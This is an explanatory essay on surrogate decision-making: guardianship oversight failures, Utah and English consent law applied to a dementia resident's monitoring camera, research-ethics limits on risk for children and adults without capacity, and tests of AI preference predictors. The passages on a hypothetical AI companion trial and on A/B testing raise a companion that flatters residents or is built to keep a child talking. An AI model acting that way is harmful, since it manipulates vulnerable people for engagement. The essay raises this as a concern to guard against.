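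Early investigations found that courts were failing to use their powers. Marian Kornicki's *In 1987, 67 reporters documented and proved guardianship is a failed system* (2026) summarises an Associated Press review of 2,200 randomly chosen US guardianship files. At least one annual financial report was missing from 48% of the files, 44% of the people had no lawyer, and courts approved 97% of petitions. Kornicki campaigns against court-appointed guardianship, but the figures come from the Associated Press.

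A 2010 investigation by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly taken a total of $5.4 million. In 12 of them, the courts had not overseen the guardian after the appointment, according to Kornicki's *Court-appointed guardianship abuse was found wherever the GAO looked* (2026). The investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under false identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and were certified in all four. Because they had selected cases of proven abuse, the 20 cases illustrate how safeguards fail but cannot be used to estimate how often they do. The agency could not determine whether abuse was widespread, and AARP still complains that data on guardianship are lacking.

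The newest evidence comes from Michigan, where spouses and adult children have no automatic power to make medical decisions. Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues studied 236 patients over 60 for whom the University of Michigan's hospital sought guardians between 2019 and 2024. Kornicki's *Who Gets Comfort* (2026) reports that courts granted 91% of the petitions. Kornicki's *The Hospital Pipeline* (2026) reports that just over half of the 211 patients who received a guardian already knew their guardian, and the rest were given a professional. Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, but only 20% returned there. Patients whose guardian was a relative or friend were much more likely to receive palliative care, regardless of their insurance.

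The study cannot establish Kornicki's inference that professional guardians serve patients worse. A patient with no friend or relative to act as guardian may also have nobody to care for her at home, and Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* (2026) describes the patients with professional guardians as especially vulnerable. Many might have needed a nursing home whoever decided for them. The difference in palliative care is more worrying, since a stranger may not know what to ask for, but differences between the patients could also explain it.

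The figures better support a list of default surrogates. Many of the patients who knew their guardians could probably have had the same people make their medical decisions in Utah without going to court. Delay matters because the patients had already spent an average of a month in hospital before the hospital filed its petition. *Prolonged Hospitalization and Adverse Events in Veterans Awaiting Guardianship* (2025) also notes that patients who have neither capacity nor a surrogate often stay in hospital longer while they wait for a guardian.

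But a list would not have prevented every petition, because hospitals also need someone to agree to where a patient will live. In Utah, agents and default surrogates cannot agree to a nursing home stay intended to last more than 100 days if the patient objects, is not terminally ill, or could reasonably live elsewhere, unless her directive specifically allows it.

Hospitals may also seek guardians for their own convenience. The Chicago Tribune's *'You're going to wish that doesn't happen to you'* (2025) reported that Chicago-area hospitals had filed hundreds of guardianship petitions in 18 months. In many cases, guardianship made it easier to discharge patients to poor nursing homes, sometimes over the objections of relatives. Illinois responded in July 2026 with a law requiring background checks, certification and independent audits for private guardians, according to Kornicki's *The hospital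 called the court* (2026). It is too early to know whether the law works.

Appeals can correct some bad appointments. *When Family Is Passed Over as Guardian* (Roman, 2026) describes a New Jersey case in which an appeals court reversed an appointment because the judge had bypassed a family caregiver without making findings of fact. But appeals and reviews depend on someone asking for them. None of the seven family guardians in a focus group before the 2021 conference had ever asked a court to restore any of their relative's rights. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* describes ending a guardianship as a long and difficult process that often leaves the person under at least a partial one. Automatic expiry dates would help because the guardian would have to justify continuing the guardianship.

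### Who may agree to the camera

In Utah, the daughter's powers under the act extend to the camera only if it counts as health care. The act's definition includes a service to "monitor" a person's illness, injury or condition, which plausibly covers a system installed to detect falls and wandering because the resident has dementia. It would probably not cover a security camera that the home installs in every room. Other laws, such as those on privacy, would apply to that camera instead.

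If the camera is health care and the woman lacks the capacity to decide about it, her appointed agent decides, or her guardian if she has no agent. If she has neither, and has no husband and has chosen no one else, her children decide. The home's owners, employees and contractors cannot serve as her agent or default surrogate unless they are family. This probably also rules out someone working for the camera company under a contract with the home.

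If the daughter knows that her mother would not have wanted the camera, she must refuse it. If she cannot tell, she must decide according to her mother's best interests, giving primary consideration to the fact that her mother put a cardigan over the lens. The daughter could still agree to the camera if the falls were dangerous enough, but she would need a good reason, particularly if a bed sensor could detect them without recording images.

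The woman's objection has a stronger effect if she disputes the finding that she lacks capacity. If she tells a nurse that she can make up her own mind about the camera, staff must treat her as having capacity unless she withdraws the objection, a second clinician confirms the finding, a court rules against her or there is an emergency. An act that clearly shows she disputes the finding is also enough, but covering the camera with a cardigan probably isn't, because it shows only that she objects to the camera. She could also disqualify her daughter as default surrogate by clearly showing that she does not want her daughter to decide for her.

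The woman, her family, the home, a public agency that protects her, or a friend with an ongoing relationship could ask a Utah court to block the daughter's decision. The court must expedite the case.

In England, an agent with power over the woman's welfare could accept or refuse the camera. Without an agent or a deputy, the staff responsible for her care would normally decide. They would have to ask the daughter's opinion and consider the woman's lifelong privacy, the cardigan and whether something less intrusive would work, but neither the daughter's opinion nor the cardigan would bind them. The lack of a separate surrogate matters most here because a home that hopes to manage with fewer night staff has its own reasons to want the camera. In Utah, the home's employees could not consent for her.

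The system also alerts staff when the woman wanders, so they may use it to stop her from leaving. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, a resident without capacity was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if she seemed content. In that case, the home needed official authorisation, which came with independent assessments and a way to challenge the arrangement in court.

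The Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in June 2026. According to barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, it held that people who lack the mental capacity to make decisions about their care can still give "subjective consent" to confinement, in which case the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights does not apply to their situation. *Beyond capacity*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that courts must now weigh several factors, including the person's own views, and that far fewer people will count as deprived of their liberty.

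The ruling gives weight to what people without capacity feel, as disability campaigners have long demanded. Yet three charities that intervened in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The ruling could leave quiet residents with less protection than those who protest. AI monitoring makes this more likely, because a resident may not realise that a sensor is alerting the nurse who keeps meeting her at the door, and her calm is then poor evidence that she consents to being monitored.

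A dispute over the camera can go to the Court of Protection even if the woman is not deprived of her liberty. She can apply without the court's permission, though she would need someone to help her. Her daughter would usually need permission unless she is her mother's appointed agent. The home's decision stands until someone applies.

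## Research rules and what a surrogate may not agree to

When the daughter decides about the camera, she can weigh her mother's privacy against her mother's safety. Suppose researchers asked to fit her mother with a sensor solely to learn how dementia disturbs sleep. The results might help other patients one day, but they would not help her mother. If the daughter had to do what was best for her mother, she would refuse every such request, even one with almost no risk.

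Research rules let surrogates agree to some of these requests, but they limit the risk. Above that limit, a surrogate's agreement does not make the research permissible, even if the surrogate is loving and well informed. The limit is a compromise between the positions that the theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick defended in their 1970s debate about research on children.

### Ramsey and McCormick on volunteering a child

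Byrne (1979), in *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children*, set out both arguments. Ramsey's runs as follows:

1. Researchers respect a human subject by making that person a partner in a common cause.
2. Only the subject's own free and informed consent creates the partnership.
3. A young child cannot consent, and a parent who volunteers the child treats the child as an adult who has chosen to join.
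4. Therefore nobody may enter a child in research unless it may help that child recover.

Ramsey applied this even to harmless touching. He called experiments unrelated to a child's own care "a sanitized form of barbarism" (quoted in Różyńska, 2025, *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*).

The second premise is the weak one. Litton (2008), in *Non-Beneficial Pediatric Research and the Best Interests Standard*, pointed out that this premise describes what researchers owe to capable adults, who can decide whether to be partners. Ramsey also required consent for ordinary medical treatment, yet he did not conclude that doctors must leave young children untreated. He could answer that treatment is for the child's own good, but then his objection to research is that it does not benefit the child, and he would need a further reason why a parent may never accept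 a trivial risk to the child for someone else's sake.

McCormick began from treatment:

1. Parents may consent to a child's treatment because we can presume that the child would agree.
2. We can presume this because life and health are goods that the child ought to choose.
3. People are social beings, so everyone ought to help others when it costs them little or nothing.
4. Therefore we can also presume that the child would agree to research that promises real benefit to others and involves no discernible risk, pain or inconvenience.

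People often fail to do what they ought, so the argument is poor as a prediction. Litton read it more charitably as a claim about what the child has good reason to accept. A third theologian, William May, objected that a small child has no moral obligations, so there is nothing the child "ought" to agree to. In May's view, parents authorise treatment because they have a duty to care for the child, and presumed consent is a fiction. His view seems right about infants, and it removes McCormick's basis for extending presumed consent from treatment to research.

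McCormick's conclusion may hold even without that step in his argument. Litton imagined a parent who drives a badly injured neighbour to hospital on a rainy day and has to take a child along. The trip exposes the child to a small risk for the neighbour's benefit, and hardly anyone would object. The comparison is not exact, because the child in the car is only present, while researchers need the child's body or behaviour to get their results. Still, the example shows that parents may sometimes put a child at slight risk for other people's benefit.

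Ramsey and the paediatric ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross worried that McCormick's reasoning would justify forcing adults into research, since they too ought to help. Litton replied that the state may not enforce a duty just because someone has it, and that capable adults have a separate claim to decide for themselves.

Byrne took a middle position. He agreed with May that presumed consent is a fiction, but thought parents could allow a harmless procedure if the child plainly did not mind it, just as they let other adults pick the child up. On this view the child's behaviour limits what the parents may permit, much as it does under later rules on assent and dissent.

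### Why the rules set a low ceiling instead of a ban

Ramsey was defending an existing approach. Many early codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code, which came out of the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors, had barred research on people who could not consent unless it would benefit them. According to Różyńska, this exclusion left them as "therapeutic orphans", with few treatments tested on patients like them. By the end of the twentieth century, most ethicists and policy makers had abandoned the approach.

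Litton uses this history to argue that allowing low-risk research does not sacrifice some children for others. If nobody may study a drug in children, doctors must either withhold it or guess the dose, which puts every sick child at risk. Every child, including those who take part, is therefore better off under a policy that allows low-risk research than under a ban. A few participants will be seriously harmed even in low-risk studies, but they too would have faced greater danger under a ban.

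The same reasoning does not support a high limit on risk. The bioethicist David Wendler gave the example of testing an HIV vaccine by injecting a few children with it and then deliberately exposing them to the virus. Such a trial might reduce every child's overall chance of infection, but the children chosen would have a strong reason to reject it. Litton added that nobody can measure how much each child gains from medical research, which is another reason to keep the risk very low.

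Litton acknowledged that the argument depends on a factual assumption that may be false for some children. A child who never sees a doctor gains little from better-tested medicines. Researchers who recruit mainly from families like hers would place the burden on those who benefit least.

Other defences of this research are less convincing. Ross thought that taking part could teach children altruism, but a baby is too young to learn it that way. Brock argued that children owe something to the earlier research subjects from whom they benefit. Litton pointed out that children never chose to accept those benefits, and that the earlier subjects gain nothing from research done now.

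### The US rules for children

The US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, divides research with children into four categories. A committee called an institutional review board decides which one applies:

1. **Minimal risk (section 46.404).** The board may approve the study even if it offers the child nothing. One parent's permission can be enough.
2. **More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit (46.405).** The expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good for the child as the available alternatives. One parent can again be enough.
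3. **A minor increase over minimal risk, with no prospect of direct benefit (46.406).** The study must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. What the child goes through must also be reasonably similar to the child's actual or expected experiences, such as medical care. Both parents must agree, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.
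4. **Anything else (46.407).** The study must offer a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children. The head of HHS must approve it after consulting experts and the public. The rule on both parents' agreement is the same as in the third category.

Parents and a local board can together approve research only up to the risk ceiling. Under the fourth category, riskier proposals go to a national official, who can approve them.

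Under Section 46.408, researchers must normally obtain the child's own agreement, called assent, as well as the parents' permission. This applies if the board judges the child capable of assent, considering age, maturity and psychological state. The board can dispense with assent if the study offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get outside it. A ten-year-old can therefore usually refuse a blood test that would help only other children, but may be unable to refuse an experimental drug that is the best hope of recovery.

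The rules also cover cases where the surrogate cannot be trusted or has little personal stake in the child. A board may waive parental permission in a study of neglected or abused children if it substitutes another form of protection. Research in the third and fourth categories requires an independent advocate for each child in state care, in addition to the guardian.

The usual US definition of minimal risk is risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, but it does not specify whose daily life. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, whose argument Różyńska describes, warned that if the standard were each child's own daily life, children in dangerous or polluted places could be enrolled in more dangerous research. Most US advisory bodies have therefore used the daily life of healthy children in safe surroundings as the standard.

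Even this standard needs some justification. Litton noted that parents let a child play football because they think the child will gain from it. Their choice does not show that a child may face the same risk without any benefit. A board can use the comparison with daily life to judge roughly how large a risk is, but it needs arguments like Litton's to justify accepting that risk.

### A court enforces the ceiling against parents

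In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's research centre in Baltimore, studied cheaper ways to reduce lead paint hazards in rented houses. Lead can damage a child's developing brain. The institute compared houses with different levels of repair and tested the blood of the young children living in them. Two families sued, alleging that it had not properly warned them about the lead in their homes.

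In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court allowed the cases to go to trial. It also held that parents cannot consent to a child taking part in research that offers the child no treatment and carries "any risk" of injury. When the institute asked for reconsideration, the court explained that it meant any identifiable risk beyond the minimal risk present in any activity.

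The court did not have to find the parents unfit. As Litton explained, the law gives parents wide authority because it presumes that they act in their children's interests. That presumption does not apply when a study is designed to offer the child no benefit. Litton thought the court was right to consider the child's best interests but wrong to examine each study in isolation, because it overlooked what every child would lose under a ban. The court's clarification weakens this criticism because it allows minimal-risk research. The ruling is still stricter than the federal rules, which allow parents to accept a minor increase over minimal risk.

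The case also illustrates Kopelman's warning. Poor families in Baltimore often lived in houses that nobody had repaired at all, so the study houses may have been safer than the alternatives. The study looked low-risk compared with those families' daily lives, but not compared with the life of a child in a lead-free home.

A limit on research that doesn't benefit the participant also gives researchers and surrogates a motive to find a benefit. In 1972 a Connecticut court let parents authorise a kidney transplant between seven-year-old twins, partly because it reasoned that the donor would benefit immensely if her sister survived. That benefit was real, but a court could use similar reasoning to approve much weaker cases.

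### Adults who lack capacity

The US has no equivalent set of federal risk categories for adults who cannot consent. Elsewhere, three sets of rules cover these adults in some detail. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets ethical principles for medical research worldwide but is not itself law. The EU's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) governs trials of medicines. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs most other research.

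All three are meant to keep researchers from using people who cannot consent when others could take part instead. The EU regulation, for example, allows such a trial only if it relates directly to a condition the person has and trials on people who can consent could not produce comparable data. Under the 2024 revision of the declaration, researchers should also weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable groups. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* reports that commentators blamed exclusion by default for "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" about some populations.

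Under the declaration and the EU regulation, a legal representative gives consent. Under the English Act, nobody consents for the person, but researchers must consult someone who cares for her or is interested in her welfare, and who is not paid to do so. If there is no such person, they must find someone unconnected with the project. They ask this adviser whether the person should take part and what she would have wanted. If the adviser thinks she would have declined, they must leave her out. A favourable answer does not authorise the research, which also needs an ethics committee's approval.

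When the research will not help the participant, the declaration allows only minimal risk and minimal burden. The English Act requires that the risk be negligible and that the research not significantly interfere with her freedom or privacy. The EU regulation allows minimal risk "in comparison with the standard treatment" of her condition, which Różyńska found could mean a risk similar to that of the treatment, much lower, or only slightly higher. On the first reading, a patient whose usual treatment is dangerous chemotherapy could face comparable danger in a study that offers her no benefit, although the dangers of chemotherapy are acceptable only because it may help her. Różyńska proposed judging the research procedures alone. Serious or moderate harm would have to be very unlikely, and researchers would have to minimise the chance of slight, temporary harm.

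The largest differences concern dissent. In the EU, researchers must respect an explicit refusal from someone who can form an opinion and assess the information about the trial. Many people with advanced dementia could never meet that test. The declaration tells researchers to respect the dissent of a participant who can give assent. The English Act goes furthest. Researchers may not do anything to which the person appears to object, even if she only shows signs of resistance, unless it is meant to protect her from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. They must withdraw her if she indicates in any way that she wants to stop. They must also respect her earlier statements and put her interests above those of science and society, as the College of Radiographers' *A simple guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains.

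The English rule on dissent is the best of the three for people with advanced dementia. It will sometimes exclude a person who was only tired or cross that day, but she loses nothing by leaving a study that cannot help her.

The ceiling also applies to people who would gladly have taken a larger risk, such as a woman who volunteered for trials all her life and might have wanted to join one more, and one could object that this insults them. There would be a case for raising the ceiling for such people if surrogates could identify them reliably, but the evidence suggests that surrogates cannot. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a 2007 study of intensive care research in which surrogates correctly identified whether patients would want to take part in only a little over half of cases. In the stroke study described earlier, surrogates' predictions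 about joining a trial were no better than chance agreement. A person who wants to accept more risk should record the decision while she can. The EU regulation leaves room for this, because its extra conditions apply only to people who neither gave nor refused consent before losing capacity.

### Emergencies with no time to ask

Some research has to begin before a surrogate can be found. A man whose heart stops in the street may need treatment within minutes, before anyone knows who he is, and doctors can improve that treatment only by studying patients like him.

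The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, allows some emergency trials without patients' consent under 21 CFR 50.24. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, and must be impracticable to run with consent. Researchers must still try to reach a patient's legal representative in the time available or, failing that, to ask a family member whether they object.

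Other safeguards replace permission. Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. A doctor not involved in the trial must agree with the review board's decision to approve it. An independent committee monitors the data, and the researchers must publish the results afterwards.

A public meeting cannot consent for the patient, who may live in another town or disagree with everyone present. It can show researchers that people object to the trial, and it makes the trial harder to hide. The main justification for the trial is that it may benefit the patient and that banning such trials would leave future patients with unproven treatments.

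The EU regulation also allows emergency trials. It does not require community consultation, but the trial must pose only minimal risk compared with standard treatment, and the investigator must know of no earlier objection by the patient. The US rule instead requires the risks to be reasonable given the patient's condition and the alternatives, so it can permit a more dangerous experiment on someone who will otherwise probably die. In the EU, researchers must seek consent as soon as possible afterwards. If the patient or representative refuses, the researchers must tell that person about the right to object to the use of the data.

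### A trial of an AI companion

Suppose a university in England wants to test an AI companion for people with advanced dementia. The device talks with care home residents about their past and plays music they used to like. Half the residents in the trial get one for twelve weeks, and the rest have their usual activities. Everyone wears a wristband that measures sleep. The device records its conversations so the developer can improve the next version.

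The ethics committee should first ask whether people who can consent could take part instead. Volunteers with mild dementia could report whether the device's voice is pleasant and its speech clear, and the researchers should run those tests first. They would then have a reason to include people who cannot consent, because the volunteers could not show how the device affects someone who no longer recognises her daughter.

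Next, the committee should assess each part of the trial separately:

| Part of the trial | Possible benefit to the resident | Main risks | Likely judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with the companion | Less loneliness or agitation, if earlier tests support this | Distress, confusion, attachment to a device that will be taken away | Acceptable if the expected benefit justifies the burden |
| Wristband | None | Irritated skin, annoyance | Acceptable, since the risk is negligible |
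| Keeping recordings for the developer | None | Loss of privacy, exposure of family secrets | Doubtful, and perhaps unlawful under the English Act |

The companion could harm a resident through conversation, for example by asking a widow about her husband and causing her to learn of his death again. The researchers could reduce this risk by giving the device some facts about each resident and having staff supervise the first sessions. If they have no evidence that the companion helps people with dementia, the committee should not count the benefit they hope for, and should hold the conversations to the same low limit on risk as the wristband.

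A limit on physical risk is not enough. The recordings cannot physically harm the resident, but keeping twelve weeks of her private conversations for a company's use could significantly interfere with her privacy. The researchers could instead delete the recordings after measuring what the trial needs.

The daughter could advise that her mother would have enjoyed the company, or that she would have hated talking to a machine, in which case her mother would not join the trial. If her mother joins and then turns away from the device, covers it or pushes it off the table, the staff should stop the session. If she keeps doing so, the researchers should withdraw her from the trial.

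It is harder to interpret when a resident doesn't protest, because a companion that flatters residents, or asks them to stay whenever they fall silent, could hold the attention of someone who would otherwise walk away. The researchers should set the device to end conversations easily. Someone with no stake in the trial should watch for distress, since the developer would like every resident to finish.

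### Tests on people who already use the product

Now suppose the developer skips the trial and sells the companion directly to care homes and families. It then gives half its users a new version and compares how long each group talks to the companion. Companies often run such comparisons, known as A/B tests, to improve their products.

In the United States, a company that pays for its own test on children is generally not bound by the rules described above, because they apply to research that HHS conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of medicines and medical devices, but a chatbot sold as a friend would usually be neither. The federal rules also define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company can argue that its test is not research because it only wants to improve its own product. Privacy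 law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. That protects the nine-year-old's data but does not limit the emotional risk of an experiment on him.

English law depends less on who is paying. According to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* guidance, the Act's research rules are not limited to the health service or other public bodies. But they cover only "intrusive" research, meaning research that would be unlawful on a capable adult without consent. Secretly recording a resident in her bedroom would probably qualify. Changing the tone of a chatbot's replies might not, because a company may be able to do that lawfully without a customer's consent. The rules also do not protect the nine-year-old, who is too young.

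The US exemption makes sense historically, since the government attached conditions to the research it funded. It makes much less sense as a way to protect children, because a child's risk does not depend on who pays for the study.

The best defence of the exemption is that companies change their products all the time. If a developer may release a new version to every user without a review board's approval, it seems perverse to require approval for trying it on half of them and measuring the results. Testing may even reveal harm that a full release would have hidden. This is a good reason not to demand full review of every change to a button or a menu, but it does not justify a test that deliberately makes it harder for a lonely child to say goodbye. Litton's case for research without direct benefit requires the risk to be low and the benefit to reach the children who bear that risk, and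 longer conversations may benefit only the company.

The boy's parents accepted the terms of service, but they could not learn from a general clause about improving the product that their son may receive a version designed to keep him talking. The boy cannot object to an experiment he doesn't know about. A proportionate rule would exempt routine changes. When a company tests features meant to change a child's mood, attachment or time spent with the product, the rule would require independent review, specific permission from a parent and an easy way to stop. The same rule could protect adults without capacity, with a surrogate giving permission instead of a parent.

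## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A preference predictor is a statistical or AI tool that estimates which treatment a patient would choose if she had capacity. Supporters hope it will predict more accurately than human surrogates, who are right about 68% of the time, and help patients who have no surrogate. The two main designs are P3, which uses what similar people say they would want, and P4, which uses the patient's own records, writing and answers. A later variant, P5, is meant for children.

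### What similar people would want

The idea began with a simple rule. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of leaving her able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on research into what most Americans want, such as a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

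They then tried the rule on scenarios that earlier researchers had put to patients and surrogates. The rule matched the patient's answer in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates did in 78.4%. Both did better than the usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many concerned the patient's current health or a familiar situation such as a coma.

The rule gives the same answer for everyone in the same condition, so it misjudges anyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. P3 is supposed to catch some of these people by taking personal characteristics into account. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, asked whether such a tool was feasible. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe how it would work:

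1. Researchers ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations.
2. They also record each person's age, gender, education, religion, health, general attitudes and relevant experiences.
3. They fit a statistical model that links these characteristics to the choices.
4. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her characteristics and her medical situation, and the model estimates how likely she is to want the treatment.

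Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They thought that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his situation, that would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too. But even a large survey would include few such men. The model would have to estimate their wishes partly from the answers of other educated people, other Native Americans and other old men, and it could easily be wrong about how these characteristics combine.

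Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use the estimate. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and the surrogate. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which doctors follow unless there is compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

### What the patient's own words suggest

P4 replaces the survey with a language model adapted to one person. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. The model keeps its general command of language, but the new texts influence its answers.

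These texts could include the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records. Better still, while she has capacity, she could answer questions about hypothetical treatments or play a game that makes her trade one value against another, such as a longer life against less pain. After she loses capacity, relatives could add what they know. Developers could also start from a model already trained on population surveys, which would combine P4 with P3. They could give the most relevant sources more weight by training on them more times.

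Earp and colleagues wanted P4 to predict which treatment the patient would choose, and also to estimate how she would want others to decide (for instance, how much say her family should have) and how strong and certain her preferences are. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Since most young women would refuse tube feeding, P3 might predict that she would too, but P4 might find signs in her own writing that she would want it.

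When Earp and colleagues made the proposal, they had little direct evidence that it would work. Language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and one fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings could answer new questions much as Dennett did. Earp and colleagues acknowledged that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. Imitating someone's style is also different from predicting their choices, so a model that sounds like the patient may seem more reliable than it is.

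Early critics Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worried that even a fine-tuned model might default to the most common view in its original training data. In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues replied that this is a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the personal texts influence the model. They added that only experiments can show how well this works.

Some experiments on related tasks support the critics. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn individuals' moral views about who should receive a transplant. Adding 20 of a person's own decisions to the prompt hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. Yet a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted about 82% of the others correctly when people had to choose. The examples contained enough information, but the language models made little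 use of it. This is evidence against simply putting a patient's history in a prompt, which is cheaper than fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning itself.

More data may not solve the problem either. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a model given hundreds of a person's survey answers can still reduce that person to a generic profile. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that models also differ in how aggressive their default treatment advice is and in how much a patient's stated values change it. So two hospitals could feed the same woman's emails into different models and get different answers about what she wants.

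Marchegiani (2026) raised a dilemma for P4. If the patient's texts contain relevant evidence about her wishes, people can read it themselves and don't need a simulation of her. If the texts contain no such evidence, the simulation has no basis. The first half doesn't account for how much text there may be. A daughter at a hospital bedside cannot read thirty years of her mother's emails. But P4 might then be most useful as a search tool. Earp and colleagues imagined it citing an email in which a man, upset that his friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it, which they cannot do with a prediction alone.

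### What an accuracy figure can hide

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a predictor is any good. Suppose 100 patients lack capacity, and 70 of them would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. A hospital that always resuscitates makes the right decision for 70% of them without knowing anything about them, but the wrong decision for all 30 who would refuse.

The share of patients who want a treatment is called the base rate. A predictor shows skill only if it does better than always giving the more common answer, so here it must be right more than 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

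Suppose a tool sorts the same patients into two groups. It gives 60 of them a 90% chance of wanting resuscitation, and 54 of those 60 do want it. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of them want it. This tool is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often patients want the treatment. But calibration is not enough to make a tool useful. A tool that gave all 100 patients a 70% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone distinguish the patients who want resuscitation from those who don't.

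If doctors followed the more likely answer for each patient, they would resuscitate the first group and not the second:

| Result for the 100 invented patients | Always resuscitate | Follow the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 70 | 78 |
| Resuscitated against their wishes | 30 | 6 |
| Denied resuscitation they wanted | 0 | 16 |

The tool is more accurate, but 16 people who wanted resuscitation would not get it. Ahmad (2025) argued in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that this error is worse than the opposite one. Wrongly withholding resuscitation can irreversibly deny someone life-saving treatment, whereas if the system misses a refusal, doctors or relatives can still review the case. Ahmad therefore proposed training these systems with a larger penalty for wrongly predicting a refusal.

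The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Let *p* be the probability that a patient wants resuscitation, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding then has an expected cost of *kp*, and resuscitating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Withholding is better only if

*p* < 1 / (*k* + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, doctors should withhold resuscitation when *p* is below 50%. If wrongly withholding it is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, they should withhold it only when *p* is below 20%. The tool gives no patient a probability that low, so doctors should resuscitate all 100 patients, as they would have done without the tool.

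But wrongly resuscitating a patient also does harm. Chest compressions can break ribs, and some survivors have severe brain damage. Doctors can often withdraw life support later, but the patient has still gone through something she would have refused. Someone who fears living with brain damage more than dying might even consider unwanted resuscitation the worse error. The right value of *k* therefore depends partly on the patient, and a predictor would have to estimate *k* as well.

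A tool can also be calibrated overall but badly wrong about a minority. Suppose that 10 of the 40 patients in the second group belong to a religious community that values prolonging life, and that 8 of those 10 want resuscitation. Only 8 of the other 30 want it. The tool's 40% is correct for the whole group, but the true figure for the religious patients is 80%.

Ahmad described a real example of this risk. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. A model trained on past orders could reproduce this gap without separating what patients wanted from how hospitals treated them. Forcing the model to predict refusal equally often for every group would not fix this, because some of the gap reflects real differences in what patients want.

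### The tests so far

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, ran the largest test, even though Starke was one of P4's early critics. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing, who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They used three models to predict the answers. One used demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

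The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The models were conventional machine-learning models rather than language models, so the study supports P3, and adding some personal data to it, more than it supports simulating the patient.

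How impressive 70.6% is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If about half did, the models learned a good deal about who wanted it, but if about 70% gave the same answer, the models did no better than guessing that answer for everyone. The comparison with partners does not show which is the case, because guessing the same answer for everyone can be more accurate than asking people who know the patient well, as it was in the stroke study described earlier. The models also had an advantage over partners because they learned from more than a thousand other people's answers to the same survey question. They may partly have learned how people answer that question, which is less useful for deciding a patient's treatment than knowing what the patient wants.

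Tests of language models have been smaller or more artificial. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample choices from 50 simulated cancer patients and asked it to predict more of their choices. It was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But the simulated patients had similar preferences, so GPT-4 could do well by learning what the average patient wanted. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear whether language models can predict the choices of people who differ from one another.

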